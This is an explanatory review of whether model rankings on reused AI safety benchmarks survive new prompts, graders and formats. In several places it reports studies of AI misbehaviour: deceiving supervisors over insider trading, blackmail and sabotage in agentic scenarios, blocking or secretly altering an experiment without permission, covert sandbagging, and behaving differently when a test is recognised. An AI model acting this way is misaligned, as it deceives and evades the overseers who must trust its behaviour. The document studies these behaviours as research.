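They borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners look for questions that favour one group of students over another of equal ability. Here the groups were five families of models, such as Llama and Qwen. For each benchmark, they kept the half of the items on which a model's family mattered least and weighted them to preserve the original mix of topics and difficulty. As a control, they also drew 1,000 random halves with the same mix. They counted two models as nearly tied if they came from different families and their original scores were within one point of each other:

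| Benchmark | Tau between full test and selected half | Near-tied pairs reversed by selected half | Near-tied pairs reversed by random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The selected half of the items reversed the order of only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families. Among near ties on MMLU-Pro, it reversed almost half. On WinoGrande, unlike the other benchmarks, the selected items caused no more reversals than random ones.

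No family gained from the selection on every benchmark, so the original tests don't simply favour one developer. Family differences also don't fully explain the extra reversals, because on the four benchmarks that had them, near-tied models from the same family changed places about 10 points more often than with random halves.

Near ties are common on the 899-item test in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*. The leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 53.2%, 3.3 points more than the runner-up. Below a small top tier, many models score between about 38% and 45%, so neighbouring ranks there mean little. The paper warns that even five-point gaps near the top of such a test may not survive resampling. That threshold is about right for two models whose mistakes are unrelated, but a smaller gap can be enough to distinguish models that make similar mistakes.

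How builders choose new items can also affect model rankings, so a newer test isn't necessarily neutral. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* admitted a question only if at least three of five leading models got it wrong. A filter like that lowers the scores of the models it uses, and probably those of closely related models that make the same mistakes.

Resampling old items is no substitute for collecting a replica, because it exaggerates how well a ranking would hold on new questions. Suppose two models are equally good and one leads on the full test by luck. A random half of the items would reverse their order only about 25% of the time, because those items are part of the test that produced the lead. Entirely new items would reverse it 50% of the time.

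Comparing a model's scores on random halves of an old test can't reveal contamination. A model that has memorised a fifth of the test has memorised about a fifth of every random half, so it keeps its unfair advantage in each one.

### When the order has held for language models

Language models have mostly kept their order when the new items tested the same skill in the same form and the models were several points apart. This was true of GSM8k and GSM1k. It was also true of the 2025 contests, where a model's rank on AIME predicted its rank on SMT well, even though the developers had trained their models on different data.

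Model rankings have held much less well between benchmarks that test different skills, or similar skills in different formats, unless every model first had the same practice. A change of format can also make most of the models impossible to rank. On USAMO, which requires full proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini again took the first three places, but the other seven models scored too close to zero to rank.

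Old benchmarks have been most misleading about individual models with far more exposure or practice than their rivals. They made QwQ-32B-Preview look better than it was on AIME 2024, and Math-Shepherd on GSM8k. A one-point lead between models from different developers is very weak evidence about which will do better on next year's questions. A ten-point lead is usually good evidence, though it is worth checking first whether the leader can complete the wording of the test's questions from memory.

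## What repeated and altered safety tests have found

Safety benchmarks measure how a model responds to harmful requests, or to harmless requests that sound harmful, whereas maths and image benchmarks measure what a model can do. Most use a fixed list of prompts and a grader that labels each response safe or unsafe, and the score is the percentage of responses with one of those labels. A refusal is sometimes the wrong response. For example, XSTest, a set that checks for needless refusals, includes a question about how to stab a balloon so that it pops.

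*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually large safety benchmark. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, hired three suppliers to write 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, privacy and defamation. A group of language models jointly labels each response, and people check a small share of the labels. The score is the percentage of responses that break MLCommons' rules.

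MLCommons turns this score into a grade by comparing it with a reference system's score. If the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its responses, any model that does so in between 1% and 3% earns a "Good". One model graded "Good" can therefore break the rules almost three times as often as another.

### The missing replica

Nobody appears to have published a safety equivalent of ImageNetV2 or GSM1k, so the evidence about rankings is indirect. An equivalent would require writing new prompts for a widely used safety benchmark after years of reuse, following the original method, and scoring the same models on both sets.

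AILuminate could provide a cleaner test than either of those. MLCommons drew its practice set, which developers can obtain, and its hidden official set at random from the same pool, with 12,000 prompts in each. Their distributions should be almost identical, so a model that did better on the practice prompts would probably have overfitted to them. The sets are also large enough to detect small effects, since chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.4 percentage points for a model that breaks the rules about 2% of the time.

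This comparison might still understate overfitting. Suppliers could write several variants of one idea, and if some went into the practice set and others into the official set, tuning on the practice prompts would improve results on both. Both sets would also need the same grader. MLCommons offers an online practice test with the official grader and an offline one with a different grader.

MLCommons doesn't appear to have published both practice and official scores for any model. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit developers from publishing practice results, although companies may discuss them internally. The rule prevents companies from advertising unofficial scores, but it also keeps the best available evidence on overfitting from the public.

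MLCommons (2026) expects AILuminate to degrade over time and plans to bring in reserve prompts when, for example, the current ones stop distinguishing between models. It could then also check whether rankings hold by scoring the same models on the old and new prompts. The new prompts would be an imperfect replica, since MLCommons would have chosen them partly to separate models better.

*AgentHarm* (2024), a test of whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks, came closer to having a held-back safety set. It used a private set of tasks, run on the research team's own installation of leading models so that the models' developers never received the tasks. A comparison made when a benchmark first appears can't show the effects of later reuse, but it is a useful baseline. If the public and private sets ranked models alike at first and ranked them differently years later, overfitting would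 be a likely cause.

Secrecy is becoming easier to arrange. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test that hid the evaluators' prompts from Google and the model's internal parameters from the evaluators. The pilot covered only one model, so it produced no ranking.

### Public prompts and unfamiliar ones

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) shows what severe contamination would look like. The researchers released 30% of the cases in their medical safety benchmark, kept the rest private, and then built two systems to exploit the public cases. One was Gemini 3.5 Flash with the public cases and the experts' recommendations added to its prompt, and the other was a small medical model trained on 330 examples. Both scored nearly perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. This gap revealed the contamination, but the systems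 were deliberately extreme, so the result is not evidence that any developer has done the same.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested existing safety filters, which are separate models that screen text for harmful content. The filter that did best on 1,300 public prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of them correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. Chance can't explain a drop of 57 points. However, the public prompts were openly harmful, while the harm in the new ones depended more on context. The filter's training data may have included the public prompts, or the filter may just be bad at recognising less obvious harm.

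*Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that AdvBench and HarmBench, two popular sets of harmful requests, contain an unrealistic number of words and phrases that openly signal bad intent, so a model's refusals may depend on those cues. A faithful replica of either set would also contain these cues.

Exposure to a published test might also make a model look less safe. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn published a scenario in which GPT-4, under pressure, traded on inside information and deceived its supervisors. Other researchers later wrote 200 versions of the prompt with the same meaning, 50 in each of four ranges of length. They ran the original and every new version 100 times on each of several models and counted how often the model went along with the trade:

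| Model | How often it broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never, on any version |
| Llama 2 | More often as prompts approached the original's length, and still often on longer ones |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Most often near the original's length, less often on much shorter or much longer versions |
| Qwen 3 | 0% on much shorter versions, about 30% on slightly shorter ones |
| Llama 3 | Over 85% on the original wording, 1% on shorter versions |

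On the original wording, Llama 3 looks far more dangerous than Claude Sonnet 4. On the shorter versions they are about one point apart.

The researchers suspect that the published text created a blind spot in newer models, though they can't explain how. The experiment doesn't show that the scenario was in any model's training data, and the scenario's creators had added a marker to help developers filter it out. Prompt length could also explain the result, since a much shorter prompt probably describes the pressure in less detail. Llama 2 also did worse on longer prompts, without any special weakness on the original. But if exposure is the cause, contamination can lower a safety score as well as raise it, so it can't be corrected for by assuming that public scores are too high.

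### The same prompts in a different set-up

Other studies keep the prompts and change how they run the test. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, scored three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 300 items from each of five benchmarks. They varied the instructions around each item, the number of worked examples, the randomness of the model's answers and the scoring method. This gave 48 set-ups for four benchmarks and 12 for the fifth, all based on choices that evaluators make in practice.

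For each pair of models, let $N_+$ be the number of set-ups in which the first model leads and $N_-$ the number in which the second leads. The flip rate is

$$\frac{\min(N_+,N_-)}{\text{number of set-ups}}.$$

It is 0 if the lead never changes hands and 0.5 if the set-ups divide evenly. These are the flip rates for the least stable pair on each benchmark, with the number of different orders in which the three models finished:

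| Benchmark | What it tests | Highest flip rate | Orders seen, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | Needless refusals | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 25.0% | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could have produced any ranking of the three models by choosing the right set-up. (Without the most random answer setting, five of the six orders remain.)

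Some of this instability comes from mixing two kinds of measurement. Li and colleagues scored the text a model wrote in some set-ups and the probabilities it gave to the possible answers in others. On TruthfulQA, the order never changed among the 12 set-ups that used probabilities, but the highest flip rate among the 36 that used written text was still 36.1%.

The flip rate also counts a lead of one item the same as a lead of fifty. The three models are similar in size, so some of the flips were probably between models that were nearly tied. These results are therefore a poor guide to how often a set-up would reverse the order of a very safe model and a very unsafe one.

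Li and colleagues also varied the items, drawing three samples of 80% of their TruthfulQA items and scoring the models in four set-ups. The order of the models stayed the same in every sample, apart from one tie. This was an easy test because the samples shared most of their items, but the result resembles the one for GSM8k, where changing the prompt reordered models more than changing the problems did.

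Changing only the grader's instructions had a smaller effect. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) took six models' responses to HarmBench and had a language model grade them under 12 differently worded sets of instructions. Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings averaged 0.89, so two wordings disagreed, on average, about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. The safest and least safe models almost never changed rank, but the four in between did, especially GLM and Claude Sonnet. In 84% of resamples of the data, at least two wordings put that pair in opposite orders.

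### How answer format changes the score

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studies scaffolds, the software that developers build around a model to divide up tasks or check its answers. Six leading models answered items from four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 of them.

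Two of the scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, while the third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce breaks a question into parts and sends each part to the model in a separate call. Most of those calls didn't include the multiple-choice options, so the model answered as if the question were open-ended. Much of the scaffold's apparent harm therefore seems to have come from the change in answer format.

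Gringras also gave five models the same items with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the safe rate by 19.6 points on sycophancy and 4.8 points on bias, but lowered accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by 9.2 points. A different scaffold, which kept the question intact, made almost no difference within either format. With multiple choice, 70.2% of answers were safe or correct both with and without the scaffold. With open-ended questions, the figures were 76.1% and 76.6%.

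A program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps between formats also include any difference between the graders. But a uniformly lenient language model would also have raised the MMLU score, which fell.

Format also changed which model came first. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored highest with multiple choice and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest without it. (Gringras used Opus to build most of the test software and acknowledges that this may have favoured it.)

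Map-reduce affected individual models far more than the averages suggest. According to Gringras's February 2026 post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Opus resisted sycophancy on 49.0% of items and Llama 4 on 11.0% when they answered directly. Under map-reduce, Opus resisted on 32.2% and Llama 4 on 29.8%. Opus still ranked higher, but its lead shrank from 38 points to about 2.

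### Whether different benchmarks agree

The February post also claims that model rankings reverse completely from one safety benchmark to another. The October 2026 revision of the paper supports a weaker claim. It estimates how reliably an average over the four benchmarks would rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.000 in February and is 0.251 in the revision, where its 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to determine whether the average is a useful score.

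One model was also mislabeled in the February sycophancy ranking. Gemini 3 Pro was listed last, at 6.0%, but an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered those items. The revision leaves out those results.

Gringras also found that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, while the scaffold explains 0.5%. This is a good reason not to compare scores from different benchmarks, but it isn't evidence that rankings change, because benchmarks that differed only in difficulty could produce the same figure.

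Ranking reversals among a few models can disappear when researchers test more models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared AgentHarm with R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe actions by AI agents. The two seemed to rank a small group of models in opposite orders, but the pattern vanished with 18 models. The agent-safety benchmarks still agreed poorly, with a median correlation of only 0.22 between pairs.

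Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, had far more data, with responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. They first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, using the formula

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ passes item } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. This is close to the one-skill model that Recht and colleagues used for ImageNet, but with a separate skill for each benchmark.

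They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results, looking for a few underlying factors that could produce the correlations among the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. For capability benchmarks, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that one factor explained 70% before any extra training.

| Trait | Benchmarks | Type of grader |
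|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (in reverse) | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained scoring model |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Text matching |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both test whether models refuse harmful requests. Different teams built them, yet models' abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. If the abilities roughly follow a normal distribution, this corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.70, which means the two tests order 15% of model pairs differently. The average tau between capability benchmarks is lower, at 0.52. This is probably the closest existing result to a replica study for safety, although the two test sets were built by different methods and both have been public for years.

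OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful, ranks models in nearly the opposite order to HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Its correlations with them lie between −0.67 and −0.77, and by the same conversion, about three-quarters of model pairs change order. The rankings differ because the benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. A model that refuses almost everything does very well on HarmBench and very badly on OR-Bench-Hard, so more items or better graders wouldn't remove the disagreement.

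Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. Contextual harm was less distinct, with a correlation of 0.65.

The exact number of traits is uncertain because one version of a standard check supported two instead of three. The three groups in the table also match the three types of grader, so the graders may account for some of the separation. AdvBench's place is especially odd because it consists of plain harmful requests, much like HarmBench, but falls in a group with a health benchmark that shares its text-matching method.

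*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) finds that HarmBench's standard, contextual and copyright prompts measure related but different traits. Rewording the grader's instructions affected scores on copyright prompts the most, changing them by up to 39.6 points. A replica of HarmBench with a larger share of copyright prompts could therefore change how models rank, even if every new prompt was faithful to the originals.

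### Rankings that depend on a handful of failures

Common safety test sets are much smaller than image test sets. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety sets typically contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often use only some of them, in one case 40. The best models fail on very few of these prompts, so a ranking can depend on a handful of responses.

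Suppose a model fails on $x$ of $n$ prompts. A standard 95% range for its true failure rate, the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from

$$B(0.025;\,x,\,n-x+1)\quad\text{to}\quad B(0.975;\,x+1,\,n-x),$$

where $B(q;\,a,\,b)$ is the point below which a share $q$ of a beta distribution lies. (If there are no failures, the lower end is 0.) This gives:

| Failures | Prompts | Observed failure rate | 95% interval |
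|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 3 | 300 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 9 | 300 | 3% | 1.4% to 5.6% |
| 120 | 12,000 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 360 | 12,000 | 3% | 2.7% to 3.3% |

If one model fails on nine of 300 prompts and another fails on three, the first model's observed failure rate is three times as high, but the confidence intervals overlap. With the same failure rates on AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts, the intervals would not overlap and the order would be clear.

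Comparing the models prompt by prompt helps less here than it did for MNIST. If the other model's nine failures include all three of the safer model's, the models differ on six prompts, all favouring the safer model. Two equally safe models would produce a split at least that one-sided about 3% of the time. This probability rises to 7% if the models share only two failures, making the split seven to one, and to 15% if they share none. The difference therefore passes the usual 5% test only if the other model also fails on all three prompts that the safer model fails. If the failures are unrelated, researchers would need roughly 770 prompts for an 80% chance of confirming a difference between true failure rates of 1% and 3%.

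These calculations assume independent prompts and a perfect grader. Beyer and colleagues note that AdvBench and XSTest contain many prompts with nearly the same structure, so 300 of them provide less information than 300 unrelated ones.

Grading mistakes matter more when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly labels 1% of safe responses as unsafe would add about three false failures to each model's total, turning three and nine into six and twelve. The order stays the same, but the second model now appears to fail twice as often as the first instead of three times as often. If the grader makes more mistakes on one model's style of answer, the order can change too. Ghosh and colleagues believe that grading errors are the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate, whose grader is designed to lean towards calling responses unsafe.

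In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that the creators of 94% acknowledged uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. Some used several graders or gave confidence intervals, but few repeated the test or tried different prompt wordings. Most of the benchmarks (89%) were based on fixed data, which makes later overfitting possible.

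The review found similar weaknesses in how benchmarks define safety. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Just 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less serious harm, so the others can rank a model with nine minor failures below one with three dangerous failures.

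## What the ranking result supports for reused safety benchmarks

Without a replica study for safety, the belief that reused safety benchmarks still rank models correctly rests on an argument from capability tests:

1. When researchers built replicas of heavily reused capability tests, models mostly kept their order.
2. Developers reuse safety benchmarks in the same way.
3. So a reused safety benchmark still orders models by how safe they are.

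The best argument for extending the ranking result to reused safety benchmarks is that the likely reasons for stable rankings aren't specific to images or arithmetic. Comparing two models largely cancels out any score inflation or extra difficulty they share.

Models can also keep their order on a replica even if safety isn't a single quality, as long as the new prompts test the same thing as the old ones. This seems realistic for refusals. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed models' responses to MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. Across the different kinds of harm, the main factor was about seven times as strong as the next. New requests of the same kinds should therefore rank models much as the old ones do.

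If developers used safety benchmarks only to choose between models, the best guess would be that any large lead would persist on a faithful replica. But developers often use these benchmarks in other ways, and the claim that a model is safe covers far more than new prompts of the same kind.

### Training on the behaviour being tested

CIFAR-10 developers mostly used test scores to choose between models, which can inflate a score only by favouring models that happened to do well on that test set. A safety team that finds a bad behaviour will often write examples of similar situations and train the model on them until the behaviour stops. This training can raise the benchmark score far more than selection can. Whether the model also becomes safer in other situations depends on how well the training generalizes.

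The effect of safety training sometimes carries over well to new tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), working across OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. On 26 tests unlike the training scenarios, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers also found that models act covertly less often when they believe they are being tested, and couldn't rule out that this explains part of the fall.

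*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, reports the broadest improvement. They replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model scored higher than one trained on the usual data with the same computing power in 44 of 53 independently built tests, by 9.1 points on average. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health.

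The new model did better partly because it was more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the other model. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at requests that neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a case where the improvement did not carry over. They work with the Claude models at Anthropic, the company that makes them. Their tests put a model in charge of tasks at a fictional organisation, where it can get its way by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs on average. The team then trained copies of it on different data:

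| Added training data | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | 1% |

The last two copies look equally safe on these tests. In a broader automated audit, the copy trained on advice did best, while training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour.

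The same thing happened with released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not Claude Opus 4.5, on scenarios like the tests. Both have blackmail rates at or near zero, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios.

A replica of the blackmail test probably wouldn't reveal this difference. New scenarios written by the original method would also resemble Sonnet 4.5's training data, so both models would probably score near zero again. Those scores would be little evidence of which model behaves better elsewhere. GSM1k likewise couldn't show whether models drilled on school maths reason well elsewhere, but people who use GSM8k usually do want to know about school maths. Few people care about blackmail in one fictional office except as a sign of how a model behaves in general.

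A ranking of models can also disappear on tests that differ from the training data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 synthetic documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, they ranked in the expected order. On five of seven chat tests, the version trained on good behavior and the one trained on bad behavior scored about the same, and each scored higher on one of the other two. On tests of the models as agents, the three averages did not differ significantly. The experiment left out ordinary safety training, so it doesn't show how finished products would rank.

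Improvements from other training have carried over to the kinds of changes a replica would make. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained models not to exceed their permissions for profit. The improvement held when the researchers changed the names and documents in the tasks, reworded the permissions, or replaced an overall limit with one for each account. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports an improvement that carried over to tasks less like the training data. After a model had trained on documents about its spec, a written account of how it should behave, further training on simple conversations improved its behaviour in complex agent tasks.

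A benchmark score doesn't show which kind of training produced it, so nobody can assume that two developers' scores are inflated equally.

New scenarios can expose behaviour that the old ones miss. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) introduces one in which a model works at a fictional AI company and has objected to an experiment on welfare grounds. Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved on the older tests, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. This is weak evidence for ranking Opus 4.5 against other models, because Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario partly by trying it on Opus 4.5. They also warn that 20 runs per model are too few for a ranking.

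### One skill or several traits

Capability rankings often survive even when a new test covers somewhat different topics, because one general skill accounts for much of the difference between models. A general skill seems to account for less of the difference in safety, so safety rankings may be more likely to change when the topics do.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks tended to rank the models similarly, and agreement between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks was often as strong as agreement within either group. Safety benchmarks described as measuring the same thing often ranked the models differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

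Some of the agreement found between benchmarks comes from the method of testing. Pairs of benchmarks that both used a language model as grader tended to agree more than pairs that claimed to measure the same concept. So the strong correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both use such graders, may overstate how well their prompts agree.

A ranking on a safety benchmark can also be stable because the benchmark measures something other than safety. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes an item saying that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that the ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. A replica of BBQ might therefore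 rank models much as the original does without showing which is least biased.

The evidence for a general safety trait is mixed. Across 33 alignment tests of 13 OpenAI models, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.107 between tests. This was above chance but fell to 0.063 after they adjusted for general capability. Models from one company may differ less in safety than models from several, which would lower these correlations. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 37 alignment behaviours within a single framework and concluded that they form a general factor. However, a shared framework can itself make results agree, as can a shared type of grader. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three traits rather than a single safety factor, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* declined to infer any common factor from agent-safety benchmarks.

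A replica of one safety benchmark could still preserve the original's ranking of models, but its builders must copy the mix of prompts more carefully than they would for mathematics. A stable ranking on HarmBench would support a claim about refusing harmful requests, but would provide little evidence about honesty or bias.

### Few failures left to count

Models that almost never fail are hard to rank even if the benchmark measures a single trait. Desai and colleagues excluded four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the median model.

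Suppose one model's true failure rate is 0.5% and another's is 1%. On 300 prompts, they would average 1.5 and 3 failures. If their failures are unrelated, the safer model would have more failures than the other about 17% of the time and tie with it about 16% of the time. The test would therefore fail to rank the safer model first almost a third of the time.

The ranking of the 2019 image models was stable partly because both tests were large and the models still made many errors. Even the best model on CIFAR-10 made about 160 mistakes on 10,000 images, and the best on ImageNet made more than 8,000 on 50,000. Many safety benchmarks are small, and models make few errors on them.

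### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an image classifier, which processes a photograph the same way whether or not it belongs to a benchmark, a language model may recognise that it is being tested (what researchers call evaluation awareness) and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, warns in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that behaviour in a test may then no longer predict behaviour in use.

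*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Scores can also improve while models recognize tests more often. According to Anthropic's assessment, Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures and mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

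Researchers disagree about how much this affects behaviour. The 2025 study of o3 found a causal effect. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites later work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

Models that recognise a test don't always behave well either. In Lynch and colleagues' scenario about the disputed experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested that it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs, more than any other model. It was almost the only model that secretly changed the experiment. It did so in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference that chance could easily produce.

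Models differ in how often they mention a test, so recognition may not change every model's failure rate in the same way, and their order may not survive. In that scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a test 60% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 25%, and the models from other companies at most 10%. Mentions are an imperfect measure of recognition, so the true differences could be larger or smaller.

If a safety benchmark's prompts look artificial, a replica's prompts written to the same instructions will too, and a model that behaves well only in tests will score well on both benchmarks.

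Real conversations are a better check. Sixteen of the 53 tests that Jagadeesh and colleagues used were based on real use of OpenAI's products, and their model did better on 14 of them. The average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, compared with an implied gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Test recognition might explain some of that difference, but so might lower failure rates in ordinary conversations, which leave less room to improve. Real conversations also can't cover some of the most serious risks, which arise in tasks that nobody yet gives to models. The UK institute points out that a model could reasonably suspect a test whenever it is given such a task.

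### Order and threshold

If none of these problems arises and a replica preserves the order exactly, the ranking would help a hospital choose the safer of two models. It would not be enough for a company that will release a model only if it fails on at most 1% of prompts, because the company needs to know the failure rate itself.

The CIFAR-10 results show how differently these two uses can turn out. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, models fell by about 0.45 on the probit scale. Here is what the same shift would do to three invented models on a safety benchmark:

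| Model | Original failure rate | Original safe rate (probit) | After the shift (probit) | Failure rate on the replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2.33 | 1.88 | 3.0% |
| B | 3% | 1.88 | 1.43 | 7.6% |
| C | 10% | 1.28 | 0.83 | 20.3% |

The ranking is unchanged, but model A now fails three times as often as the 1% limit allows. To stay within that limit on the replica, a model would have needed an original failure rate of about 0.28%.

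This example is only an illustration. The shift was measured on small pictures of objects such as frogs and trucks, and nobody knows how large it would be for a safety benchmark. New prompts could also be easier than the old ones. The example shows only that a ranking can stay the same when the failure rates are badly wrong, and that a modest shift multiplies the failures of the safest models by the largest factor.

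The ranking could tolerate some unequal inflation, but A would fall level with B if A's score shifted by about 0.9 instead of 0.45. Training on scenarios like the tests moved Claude Sonnet 4 from 22% to 1%, a gain of about 1.55 on this scale. If A owed its score to a similar gain, and 30% of that gain failed to carry over to new situations, A would lose its lead over B.

A limit set relative to another model is less fragile. If AILuminate's reference system broke the rules in 2% of its responses, models graded "Good" would do so in 1–3% of theirs. The same shift would raise the reference rate to 5.4% and the "Good" range to 3.0–7.6%. Those models would all keep their grade, because their rates would still be between half and one and a half times the reference rate. But you could not tell from the grades that every system now broke the rules at least two and a half times as often.

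Even an accurate failure rate on a benchmark differs from the rate in use, because benchmarks contain a larger share of harmful or difficult requests than real users send. A release limit on failures therefore also requires an estimate of how often users will send each kind of request.

### Designing a matched safety replica

A direct test would start with a public benchmark that developers have reused for years and whose creators documented how they wrote the prompts. New writers would follow the same instructions and match the original mix of harms, lengths and styles. They shouldn't filter prompts by how particular models respond, and if they use people's ratings to match the prompts, they need separate ratings to check the match.

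The builders should run the old and new prompts together, with the same settings and the same grader, rather than rely on published scores for the old prompts. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier collection of results, for the three models that both had tested. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others where the answer format mattered. These figures are rough because they cover only three models, but they show that a new set-up alone can change a ranking.

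Scoring both sets of prompts with a second grader would help find models that have learned to score well with the first one in particular. Similarly, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained models on scores from one of two graders, then evaluated them on 72 new tasks with the other.

The study would need many models from several developers, including some whose training ended before the benchmark's release. Those older models can't have trained on its prompts, so a drop in their scores would mostly reflect harder prompts. Larger drops among newer models with similar original scores would suggest overfitting or contamination. Kutasov and colleagues used this idea in choosing Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for their experiments, since Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the blackmail scenario.

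A safety benchmark must also produce enough failures to tell models apart. About 770 prompts can separate true failure rates of 1% and 3%, but separating 0.5% from 1% takes about 4,700 under the same assumptions. Running the same 300 prompts many times takes less work than collecting new ones, but it only makes the result for those 300 more precise.

A replica can't detect training that works only on one type of scenario, so its builders should add situations that test the same behaviour in a very different form. They would also need to know which tests were built after a model's training and which resembled its training data. Developers have begun to publish some of this information. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, OpenAI added a clarification about which alignment tests it had built after training.

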